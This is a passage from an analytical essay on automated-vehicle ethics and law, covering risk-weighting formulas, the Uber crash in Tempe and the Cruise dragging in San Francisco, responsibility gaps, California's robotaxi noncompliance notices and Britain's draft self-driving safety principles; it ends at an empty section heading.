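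The worst-off principle also depends on a less obvious choice, the power to which harm is raised. Geisslinger and colleagues base the principle on the greatest possible harm, regardless of probability, and raise that harm to a power so that very unlikely disasters don't dominate the decision. Suppose path A carries a 2% chance of a slow collision with a harm of 0.2 to the pedestrian, and path B a 0.5% chance of a faster one with a harm of 0.6. The pedestrian's risks are still 0.004 and 0.003, and the passenger's are unchanged and involve only minor harm. With equal weights, the car takes path A if the power is 10 and path B if it is 20. A parliament could vote for equal weights without realising that the power determines who bears the risk.

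Mistakes in the formula are also hard to spot, so a legislature would need somebody who could catch them. As printed in 2022, the formula averages the overall risk but not the discount for responsibility. With two road users and a discount of 0.6 for the one at fault, these two terms together would reward the car for putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to prevent this, so the missing average is presumably a notation error.

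Learned components can shift risk too. If the neural network underestimates the pedestrian's chance of a collision by half on both of the original paths, perhaps because its training data included few people in wheelchairs, the car calculates a cost of 0.0045 for path A and 0.00675 for path B, and chooses A. The wheelchair user ends up in more danger even though the formula treats everyone alike. In the 2018 consultation, 69 of 115 respondents favoured audits of training data to reduce bias, though several thought testing the finished system's behaviour would be more useful.

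An ethical goal function can also omit something important. The planner counts only the risk of collisions, so it doesn't consider a patient waiting in an ambulance, however urgent the case. Reed and colleagues are right that nobody can list every situation in advance, but it may be just as hard to identify everything the function should include.

Anyone on the street can see a car cross a double yellow line, and other drivers can plan on the assumption that it won't. But no one can tell from the rule how much delay was accepted for how much safety. Anyone who can read a goal function can see that trade-off, though a cyclist on the road can't tell what the car will do next. Reed and colleagues themselves stress predictability, and cite a finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. The need for predictability is a good reason to keep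 rules as the default and let the function override them only within narrow, published limits.

### Whether a car can learn values

Reed and colleagues claim that a car cannot learn a goal function and that people must write it. In 2024, Gros and three co-authors, two of whom had also worked on the 2021 paper, also argued against relying on learning alone. They criticised GAIA-1, a model that Wayve trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London, for lacking explicit ethical goals. But they describe GAIA-1 as a model that predicts and generates driving videos, so it is a poor test of whether a system can learn how to weigh one person's safety against another's.

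"Cannot be learned" looks too strong in 2026 as a claim about prediction. The voting models at the Pittsburgh food charity usually predicted people's choices correctly. Language models can discuss moral dilemmas they have not seen, and some driving models now write out their reasoning, so the objection that a learned system can offer no justification is weaker than it was in 2021. However, a written explanation may not describe what caused the car to act. No published test seems to settle how well such systems apply human values in unfamiliar traffic.

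The claim is more convincing against learning from driving behaviour alone. Many people speed, so a car that copied them would learn to speed, even in places where those same drivers would say nobody should. It could not distinguish a justified exception from a bad habit. Training on people's considered judgements would avoid some of this, but the developer would still have to decide whose judgements to use, the same problem of authority that arose with the voting system.

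Gros and her co-authors also concede that learned systems need explicit goals, because developers use them to select training data and evaluate the results. Human choices therefore shape both kinds of system, and the practical difference is how easily a public body can find and change those choices. A ministry that decided cyclists deserved more protection could change a weight in a goal function. The maker of a learned model would have to retrain it, then check that it gave cyclists more room without driving closer to pedestrians.

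## Two crashes, in Tempe and San Francisco, and who answered for them

Publishing a car's goals, or making them easy to change, does not settle who is responsible when the car hurts somebody. Two crashes in the United States show how prosecutors and regulators have dealt with that question so far. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. Both cars misread what was happening around them and then did what they were programmed to do in the situation they had mistakenly identified, and neither had to choose between two lives.

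### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about ten at night, away from any crosswalk. The Uber car, a modified Volvo, came towards her at about 45 miles per hour, the speed limit. Its automated system was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, a paid operator, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and she died at the scene.

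The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) puts the first detection 5.6 seconds before impact:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction and response |
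|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Either stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | First stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer round it |
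| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer round; the system holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alert and starts to slow gently |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The constant reclassification probably did more harm than any single wrong label, because each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions and so could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It could have predicted a pedestrian crossing there, but only if it had consistently classified her as one.

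The wrong labels were failures of perception, but ignoring her past positions was a failure of judgement. A driver who can't tell whether the shape ahead is a bicycle or a person can still see it getting closer to the car's lane and slow down until they know more. The car was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact. Braking at under 3 metres per second squared, far less than in an emergency stop, would have been enough to avoid hitting her.

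Once the system recognised the danger, two design choices delayed the braking. The first was the one-second pause, during which the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added it because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The second was that if the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the car would only slow gently and sound an alert, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe.

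By a rough calculation, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 18 miles per hour instead of 39 if the brakes had reached the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared at once, 1.2 seconds before impact. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so removing the pause alone would have cut the speed only to about 35.

Uber had in effect made a moral decision in advance by weighing the danger of braking unnecessarily against the danger of failing to brake for a person. After the crash, it changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the label changed and braked to reduce the severity of a crash. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

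### The operator and the company

Vasquez's phone records show she was streaming a television programme. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. Her lawyers later said she had been listening to the programme and checking work messages. Either way, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

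The National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators, and failure to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The others were Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

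Uber had made it easier for one person's lapse to kill someone. It disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Less than five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The alert from Uber's own system sounded only a fifth of a second before the impact, too late to help.

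In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who took the case because the local prosecutor had a potential conflict of interest, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. But in 2020 a grand jury in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on terms that neither side disclosed.

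### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in the lane next to a Cruise robotaxi, knocking her into the taxi's path, and fled. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the taxi's sensors registered the first collision, but it slowed only marginally before hitting her too. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash, thought the taxi could not have predicted it.

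After the initial impact, the taxi stopped with the woman underneath it. Then, as the engineer Dan Luu stresses in notes on the crash, it set off again and dragged her 20 feet. The dragging was more avoidable than the impact. She survived with serious injuries.

The taxi was pulling over because its designers wanted it to clear the traffic lane after a minor collision. This is usually sensible, since a car stopped in a busy lane can cause another crash. Exponent traced the decision to the system's errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. The system mistook the frontal collision for a side collision, and its rule for side collisions was to pull over rather than stay put.

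All three were failures of perception, but the taxi's response was also a failure of judgement about the situation. Its sensors had just registered a collision involving a pedestrian a car's length ahead, and the taxi had then hit something itself. Most drivers who lost sight of a person at that point would get out and look rather than conclude that she had gone. The software had no way to check whether its usual rule was safe in this case. In Rasmussen's terms, it applied a stored rule where it needed knowledge-based reasoning.

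The rule also exposes a weakness in the idea of a minimal risk condition. When a taxi has stopped on top of someone, driving to a better place is more dangerous than staying still. Koopman (2024), an engineer who analysed the crash using the outside investigators' reports, doubts that seeking such a condition is an adequate strategy in complicated situations. Exponent's finding that a human driver would have done better supports this doubt.

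The moral judgement here was simple. Nobody at Cruise thought that clearing a lane was worth dragging a person, and an engineer asked beforehand would have said so. The difficulty was getting the car to recognise that moving would drag someone, or to stay still if it could not rule that out. A good stored rule would have been to stay still until the car knew where the pedestrian was.

### What Cruise told the regulators

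Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next morning. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed in that meeting that the taxi had moved again and dragged the woman. Cruise acknowledged in a statement that the DMV had given this reason.

Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Fortune (2024) describes the firm's report as a rebuke to managers for poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. According to the report, Cruise staff at first thought they had shown the regulators a video of the dragging, and learned only later that streaming problems had kept the regulators from seeing that scene. That may explain why the regulators missed it, but not why nobody in the room told them about the dragging.

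Smith (2024), a law professor at the University of South Carolina, noticed that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise's owner, GM, as well as Cruise. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length, which makes it a good source on what Cruise's staff knew. It contains nothing about GM's internal discussions, so it is little help in establishing what GM knew.

The penalties came from several bodies:

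- The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, imposed a penalty of $112,500 in 2024 for withholding information.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, settled for $1.5 million in September 2024 over incomplete crash reports.
- The US Department of Justice obtained a $500,000 criminal fine two months later. Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it met certain conditions for three years.

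These come to about $2.1 million, well below the $8 million to $12 million that Cruise paid the injured woman, according to press reports. The company lost far more in other ways. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its employees. GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

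All three financial penalties were for what Cruise told officials or failed to tell them. Only the suspended permits and a recall, in which Cruise changed the software of 950 cars, dealt with how the taxi behaved, including the pull-over. If Cruise had fully described the dragging on the first morning, it might have paid little beyond compensation to the woman and the cost of the recall.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

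A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person or organisation can fittingly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in a 2004 article about machines that learn. He started from the ordinary assumption that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour well enough and control it. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, and there would be no point in blaming the machine.

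Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined such a weapon committing a war crime. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose the wrong target. The officer who sent it into battle did not control which target it chose. The weapon cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because somebody must be able to answer for each death in war.

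The argument fits neither crash very well, though it carries over naturally to driverless taxis, with engineers in place of the programmers and an operating company in place of the officer. People at Uber decided that the software should ignore an object's history whenever its label changed, and they chose the braking delay. Pedestrians cross roads away from crosswalks every day. At Cruise, somebody decided when a taxi should pull over, and a person ending up underneath a car is rare but not unimaginable. The people who made these choices could have predicted the danger and done something about it.

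Matthias's argument may apply better to a car driven by one large trained network, since its engineers may be unable to predict what it will do at a particular junction. Even then, a company that puts such a car on the road knows that it cannot predict everything the car will do. People who keep dangerous animals are in a similar position, and the law has long made many of them pay for the damage even if they could not have foreseen the particular bite.

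Simon Burton and colleagues, a group that included engineers, philosophers and lawyers, divided the problem into three gaps in a 2020 article called *Mind the gaps*:

- A semantic gap exists when developers cannot completely specify what they intend the system to do. Cruise wanted its taxis to end up somewhere safe after a collision. It specified that they should pull over, which usually amounts to the same thing.
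- A responsibility gap exists when the normal conditions for holding someone morally responsible are missing. An engineer who wrote part of Uber's tracking software might have known nothing about the braking delay.
- A liability gap exists when the normal conditions for compensating victims are missing. This might happen if an injured pedestrian had to prove which piece of software was defective.

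Distinguishing three gaps is more useful than describing a single one, because one can exist without the others. The semantic gap was wide in the Cruise case, yet the victim seems to have received a large sum. Germany's strict liability can close the liability gap without affecting the other two. The engineer in the second example may be blameless, but Uber isn't, because a company can be expected to check how its braking and tracking software work together.

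### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will be held responsible than that no one will be. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 article, Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where she thinks early accounts blamed the operators too much.

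Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of a crumple zone. She was the only person prosecutors charged, and she had one second left to correct errors that had been building up for more than four. But she had far more control than the phrase suggests. Watching the road was her whole job, and according to the NTSB she could probably have prevented the death by doing it. The case for calling her a crumple zone would be much stronger if she had been watching but had reacted too slowly.

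The better complaint is that Vasquez was the only one prosecuted over the Tempe crash. Both she and Uber did something wrong, and Uber should have expected her kind of failure. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention, and one operator working alone is worse at it than two. A court can convict both a lorry driver who falls asleep at the wheel and the haulage firm that gave him an impossible schedule.

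Cruise had no operator in the driver's seat to serve as a scapegoat, and the blame went to the company and its executives. But other people may take the operator's place. In Germany, a technical supervisor might approve a manoeuvre after receiving data from the vehicle that leave out a cyclist. She could then be in much the same position as Vasquez, although she might have done nothing wrong. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act protects the user by granting immunity from most driving offences while the car drives itself.

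### The reply that organisations are responsible

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether one appears depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, and that complicated technology does not make one inevitable. Daniel Tigard denied the gap outright in a 2021 article, *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. On this view, a harm that nobody has answered for shows only that the law has not yet held the organisation that caused it to account.

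The two crashes mostly support this. The NTSB identified many specific failings at Uber. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but criminal law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and is hard to apply to corporations, so the lack of charges does not show that nobody was responsible. Responsibility is even clearer in the Cruise case, because one company designed the taxi, ran the service and hid what had happened.

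The reply accounts less well for what people want after a death. John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people look for someone who deserves to suffer for a serious wrong, but a machine cannot deserve to suffer. A fine may deter a company, but the company feels no guilt, and the cost falls on shareholders who did not design the braking system. A company can also sell the business involved, as Uber did with its self-driving unit in December 2020, before Vasquez's case had ended. These problems don't show that nobody can be held accountable, but they are reasons to hold particular managers accountable as well as the company.

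### California's notices of noncompliance

If organisations are responsible, the police need some way to act against them. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a taxi run by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* quotes the department's explanation that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". The officers could not write a ticket because a ticket has to go to a licensed driver.

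A 2024 California law closed this gap on 1 July 2026 by letting officers issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the manufacturer. In the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026), a DMV spokesman says the manufacturer was chosen because it is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". On this view, responsibility falls on whoever can stop the offence from happening again, which leaves open who deserves blame for the last one.

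California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. An officer sees what looks like a traffic violation. If she stops the car, she can tell the company's remote operator that a notice will follow.
2. She leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers, hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene, or sends it to the company's address.
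3. The company forwards the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. If the officer thought the car's driving put people at risk of injury, she can mark the notice for priority review, and the company then has 24 hours.
4. The DMV reviews the incident and investigates if necessary.

If the company cannot fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. Jacobs explains in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* that the department can also limit where a fleet drives, how fast and in what conditions. These limits are more precise than the all-or-nothing suspension Cruise received, and could be a much heavier penalty than a traffic fine.

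However, a notice carries no fine or penalty points, so Waymo pays nothing directly when one of its cars runs a red light. It does pay for parking violations, which are charged to the registered owner. According to Gazetteer SF, Waymo ran up $957,008 in parking fines in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026.

In the Popular Science article, Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compares California's scheme to pollution permits. A power station that emits too much gets a notice of violation, and may lose its permit if it carries on. The comparison is a good one, but a pollution permit sets a limit on emissions, while the DMV's procedure doesn't limit how many notices a fleet may collect. Points on a licence would be no guide to setting that limit. California can suspend a driver who gets four points in a year, and Waymo, with over 1,200 cars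 in the Bay Area, could reach four in an afternoon while driving better than most people. The sensible measure would be notices per million miles, weighted by how dangerous each violation was.

Notices also cannot compensate anybody, and they depend on an officer seeing the offence. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, warned in its comments on the draft rules that the form raised many difficulties for police, and it wanted a notice to be as easy to issue as an ordinary ticket. The procedure has no provision for a car that broke a rule for a good reason, such as making way for an ambulance, so the DMV would have to deal with that in its review.

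If an officer had issued a notice in San Francisco in 2023 and marked it for priority review, the DMV would have had it within a day or so. But the most important fact, that the taxi had stopped and then moved again, was in Cruise's recordings. The company that receives a notice also passes it on and holds most of the evidence. The threat to its permit is meant to keep the company honest, as it was in 2023.

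### The first months

The DMV does not seem to have published a count of notices, so outsiders can't tell whether officers issue them often. The most important event since July has been an 11 November order barring driverless Waymos from California's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes the incidents behind the order, in which three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame and another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV called the vehicles an imminent hazard and said the incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had supposedly corrected the problem in May.

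The order shows that the DMV will act against the biggest company in the industry before anyone has been hurt, and that it can do so without stopping the whole service. Waymo may still drive on other streets, and Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company suspended freeway trips in other states too. But the order isn't evidence that police notices work. According to CBS News, the DMV cited the incidents, not police notices, in its explanation, and it could restrict permits long before July. The notices might add information about less spectacular offences that never become viral videos.

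The notices may matter more in court. Garcia (2026), in the legal commentary *Calif. AV Notices Reshape Crash Data Preservation, Discovery*, suggests that they could quickly affect civil discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over evidence. A dated official notice would make it hard for a company to claim it had no reason to keep the data from a particular trip.

Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports on a new law that will fine companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. It takes effect in July 2028. The 30-minute threshold is long, given that rules adopted in April already require companies to move their cars out of a designated emergency area within two minutes of an instruction.

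### No federal law on liability

The United States has no federal statute assigning liability for injuries caused by automated vehicles. NHTSA sets safety standards and can order recalls, while the states license drivers and run the courts where injured people sue. Federal law expressly provides that a manufacturer that meets the safety standards can still be liable under negligence and product liability law. A pedestrian's chances of compensation may therefore depend on the state where she was hit. Because companies such as Uber and Cruise have settled, courts have had few chances to decide what negligence and product liability law require in these cases.

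In 2017, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have set national rules for autonomous vehicles, but the Senate never passed it. A new version, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, came before a House subcommittee early that year and does not appear to have become law. It is mainly about safety requirements and how much power the states should keep over vehicle design. Even if it passed, Arizona's courts would probably still decide who pays for a crash like the one in Tempe.

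## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and its safety principles

Britain has a national law on matters that the United States leaves mostly to state courts and permit offices. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a named company to answer for how each self-driving vehicle drives. Ministers may not authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. In June 2026 this scheme was not yet in force, and the principles were still a draft.

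### The company, the user and the operator

A vehicle passes the act's self-driving test if its makers intended it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Ministers apply the test to particular places and conditions, so a car might pass for motorways but not for towns.

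The act divides responsibility for an authorised vehicle as follows:

| Party | Likely to be | Responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | The maker or software developer | Ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test |
| User-in-charge | A person on board who could take control but is not driving | A driver's other duties, but not how the vehicle drives itself |
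| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | A taxi or delivery company | Detecting and dealing with problems on journeys without a user-in-charge |

Suppose a woman is reading in her own car while it drives itself along a motorway. If the car speeds, she commits no offence. If it signals her to take over, it must give her enough time to prepare and must keep driving safely in the meantime. Once that time runs out, she is liable like any other driver, whether or not she has touched the wheel. But she keeps her immunity if the offence happens because the car doesn't deal safely with her failure to respond. Her position is much better than Vasquez's in Tempe because she has no duty to watch the road.

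Her immunity has other limits. She must still pay tolls, and she is responsible for where the car is parked if she gets out and leaves it. She loses her immunity if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to. In court, she would have to prove she was the user-in-charge at the time, and the best evidence would probably be the car's records.

Vehicles that need no user-in-charge have both a self-driving entity and an operator. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* lists keeping the vehicle roadworthy and responding to breakdowns among the operator's tasks. In a crash like Cruise's, the self-driving entity would be responsible for the rule that made the taxi pull over, and the operator for any failure to notice that a woman was trapped underneath. One firm could presumably hold both roles, but separating them would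 still help a regulator decide which licence to act against.

The UK Parliament also made it a crime to run a vehicle that nobody is in a position to control, unless the vehicle is authorised and a licensed operator oversees the journey. If the offence causes a death, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Companies inside the scheme mainly risk losing their authorisation. The transport secretary may suspend an authorisation after a single traffic infraction, which is anything the vehicle does that would be an offence if a person were driving.

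For this purpose, ministers must assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind. A human driver's defence for mounting the pavement to save a life depends on why he did it, so it is unclear how ministers would treat a car that did the same. They don't have to act on every infraction and could overlook this one, but a company designing the car's software would not know that in advance.

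### Who pays after a crash

An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the injured people directly, even if nobody was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the vehicle's maker. The insurer can pay less if the injured person's carelessness contributed to the accident. The policy may also exclude the owner's injuries if they altered the software or skipped an update they should have known was critical to safety.

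The insurer's duty may not cover the supervised robotaxis that have carried passengers in London since September 2026. Under the 2018 act, a vehicle is driving itself only if nobody controls it and nobody needs to monitor it. If a supervisor has to watch the road and be ready to intervene, the taxi arguably doesn't meet that definition, even while the software does all the steering and braking.

A pedestrian hit by such a taxi could still claim on its ordinary motor insurance, but would normally have to show that somebody was at fault. The supervisor could not rely on a user-in-charge's immunity either, because that applies only to authorised vehicles. Oddly, people on the street have less protection from a vehicle still on trial than they would from one that ministers had approved.

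An insurer's chances of recovering money from the maker depend on product liability law, which the European Union has strengthened. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Claimants need not prove that the maker was careless, but they must show that a defect caused the harm. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. They can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Insurers that have paid a victim can use the same rules.

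The directive should therefore make it easier for German insurers to recover money from makers, but it does not bind Britain. It also deals better with errors like those in Uber's tracking software than with moral choices. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. If a car deliberately hit one cyclist to avoid two pedestrians, a court would have to decide whether the cyclist was entitled to expect something else.

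### The careful and competent driver

The act leaves what counts as safe to a statement of safety principles, to which the transport secretary must have particular regard when applying the self-driving test. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper open for comment from 17 June to 9 September, contains the draft statement. Under the draft, automated vehicles would have to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

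This standard is stricter than it may sound, because average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The act would also have allowed a higher standard. The Law Commissions had earlier asked about three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed only that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general.

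The Department for Transport chose the careful and competent driver as its standard partly because a draft United Nations regulation uses the same one, and the department feared that a stricter British standard would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits. It also found no agreed way to define or measure a higher standard. In six public workshops that the department commissioned, participants moderately supported "careful and competent" but often found it ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority defines the standard more exactly for the lane-keeping systems it assesses, as a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

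Some people wanted a numerical standard instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department replied that small trials cannot produce enough data. In a hypothetical case where human drivers kill one person every 200 million miles, a trial fleet of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need 40 years to cover that distance once. Minor collisions are more common and would provide enough data sooner, but they may not predict deaths very well.

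The draft therefore describes behaviour that an examiner can test. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers are. This does not quite follow because, as some respondents to an earlier call for evidence noted, automated vehicles vary less than people and may be consistently wrong. A fleet that misjudges an unusual junction repeats the mistake every time one of its cars arrives, whereas a single driver's mistake endangers only the people there at the time.

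### The ten principles

In shortened form, the draft principles are that self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. maintain control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety in Great Britain for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
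8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. operate autonomously only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

Most of these principles would be familiar to a driving instructor, but the tenth is more technical. Under it, any human driving data used to support a safety claim should come from comparable places and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This partly answers the objection that a car trained on ordinary driving would learn to speed.

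The principles are not ranked. When the ambulance waits behind a car at the crossing, the seventh principle supports putting the man with the walking frame first, while the eighth supports some response to the ambulance. The first requires the car to obey a code whose duties conflict. A minister assessing the car would have to decide whether its solution was acceptable, but the draft provides no test for that.

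### Principle 6 and the distribution of risk

Principle 6 comes closest to addressing who should bear risk. Under this principle, a vehicle should keep the risk to its occupants and others as low as possible, without causing a "disproportionate" rise in the danger that any one group on the road faces. If a dangerous situation still arises, it should try to do as little harm as it can.

The wording matters because a fleet can save lives overall while making some people less safe. The table gives invented numbers of deaths a year, for groups of equal size:

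| | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Cyclists | 20 | 23 | 18 |
| Total | 60 | 45 | 46 |

Fleet A saves one more life than fleet B, but three more cyclists die than with human drivers. Whether principle 6 rules out fleet A depends on whether this 15% increase is disproportionate. The draft doesn't specify whether to compare the increase with the change for other groups, the total number of lives saved, or how much cyclists themselves gain from the technology. The department explains the principle more strictly, saying it wants no group to become less safe for the sake of the overall improvement, and fleet A clearly fails that standard.

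The government's earlier plan was also stricter than the draft. PACTS (2024), the transport safety council, reported in a briefing that the government planned a principle on equality and fairness that would aim to ensure automated vehicles did not adversely affect vulnerable road users. The word "disproportionate" allows some adverse effect, so removing it would bring the draft closer to both the earlier plan and the department's explanation.

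Both versions are easier to satisfy than the German Ethics Commission's condition that programming reduce everyone's risk equally. Even fleet B would fail that condition, although it makes everyone safer, so the British approach seems better here.

It would be hard to enforce, however. Ministers authorise a vehicle before it has driven enough miles to show who gets hurt, and the draft does not define "group". Cyclists appear in accident statistics, but some other groups are harder to count. Respondents to the call for evidence doubted that cars would reliably recognise wheelchair users, people with guide dogs, or pedestrians with darker skin. If a fleet hit two wheelchair users in a year, nobody could tell from that number alone whether their risk had risen. Tests of how often the car detects a wheelchair would reveal a problem much sooner, and ministers could require them before authorisation.

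Principle 7 allows a car to take extra care around children and older people, which is different from preferring their lives in an unavoidable accident. A car that slows down beside a school gives children more protection without steering towards an adult. But the draft does not clearly separate the two, because it has no equivalent of the German act's ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics. A maker might argue that steering towards whoever is most likely to survive is simply a way to minimise harm.

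### Who answered the call for evidence

The department had asked for evidence from June to September 2025. It received 80 responses, 65 from organisations and 15 from individuals, according to its summary, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). Eleven of the organisations were safety or road-user groups, ten did research, consultancy or professional work, and nine were insurers. Vehicle developers and trade bodies sent seven responses each. No academic institution responded, and neither did any disability group, which is worrying given how many of the concerns involved disabled people.

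Of the 59 who answered the question, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness. The few who opposed it thought that the UN rules already covered fairness, or that it had nothing to do with road safety.

Respondents disagreed more about the safety standard. Some thought "careful and competent" meant accepting the present number of deaths and was too low a bar for machines that don't get distracted. Others considered it realistic and warned that a higher standard would raise costs and keep safer vehicles off the road. Both could be right, because a stricter standard may prevent deaths that the excluded vehicles would have caused while allowing more deaths caused by the human drivers those vehicles would have replaced.

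Respondents also disagreed over whether companies should have to report near misses. Many wanted them to, since a car that repeatedly brakes inches from cyclists may be dangerous long before it hits one. Several from the industry said near misses were neither a useful nor a practical measure. Human drivers don't report theirs, so it would be difficult to compare automated vehicles with them, but a regulator could still use the reports to see whether a fleet was getting better or worse.

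### Why explainability was left out

Explainability means that someone can find out why a vehicle behaved as it did. The Department for Transport had proposed leaving it out of the principles, along with cyber resilience and the ability to drive without human monitoring. Of 61 respondents, 61% agreed with the proposal and 26% disagreed. The question covered all three omissions together, so the responses do not show how many people wanted explainability included.

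Those who did want it argued that people would not trust a car whose behaviour nobody could explain, and that without explanations it would be harder to oversee the ethics of safety decisions or check that they were fair. But the department wrote in the consultation paper that explainability and cyber resilience were "best dealt with elsewhere". It pointed to another document that sets out its approach to cyber resilience, but to none for explainability.

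This decision is defensible because the statement helps ministers judge whether a vehicle drives safely, and a car can drive safely even if its software is hard to interpret. The act also gives ministers separate powers to demand information from companies, but these mainly help officials investigate. A cyclist who wants to know why cars keep passing so close to her has no right to an explanation under the principles. Principle 6 would also be easier to apply if a vehicle's maker had to explain how its software distributes risk.

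### Whether the procedure gives stakeholders a say

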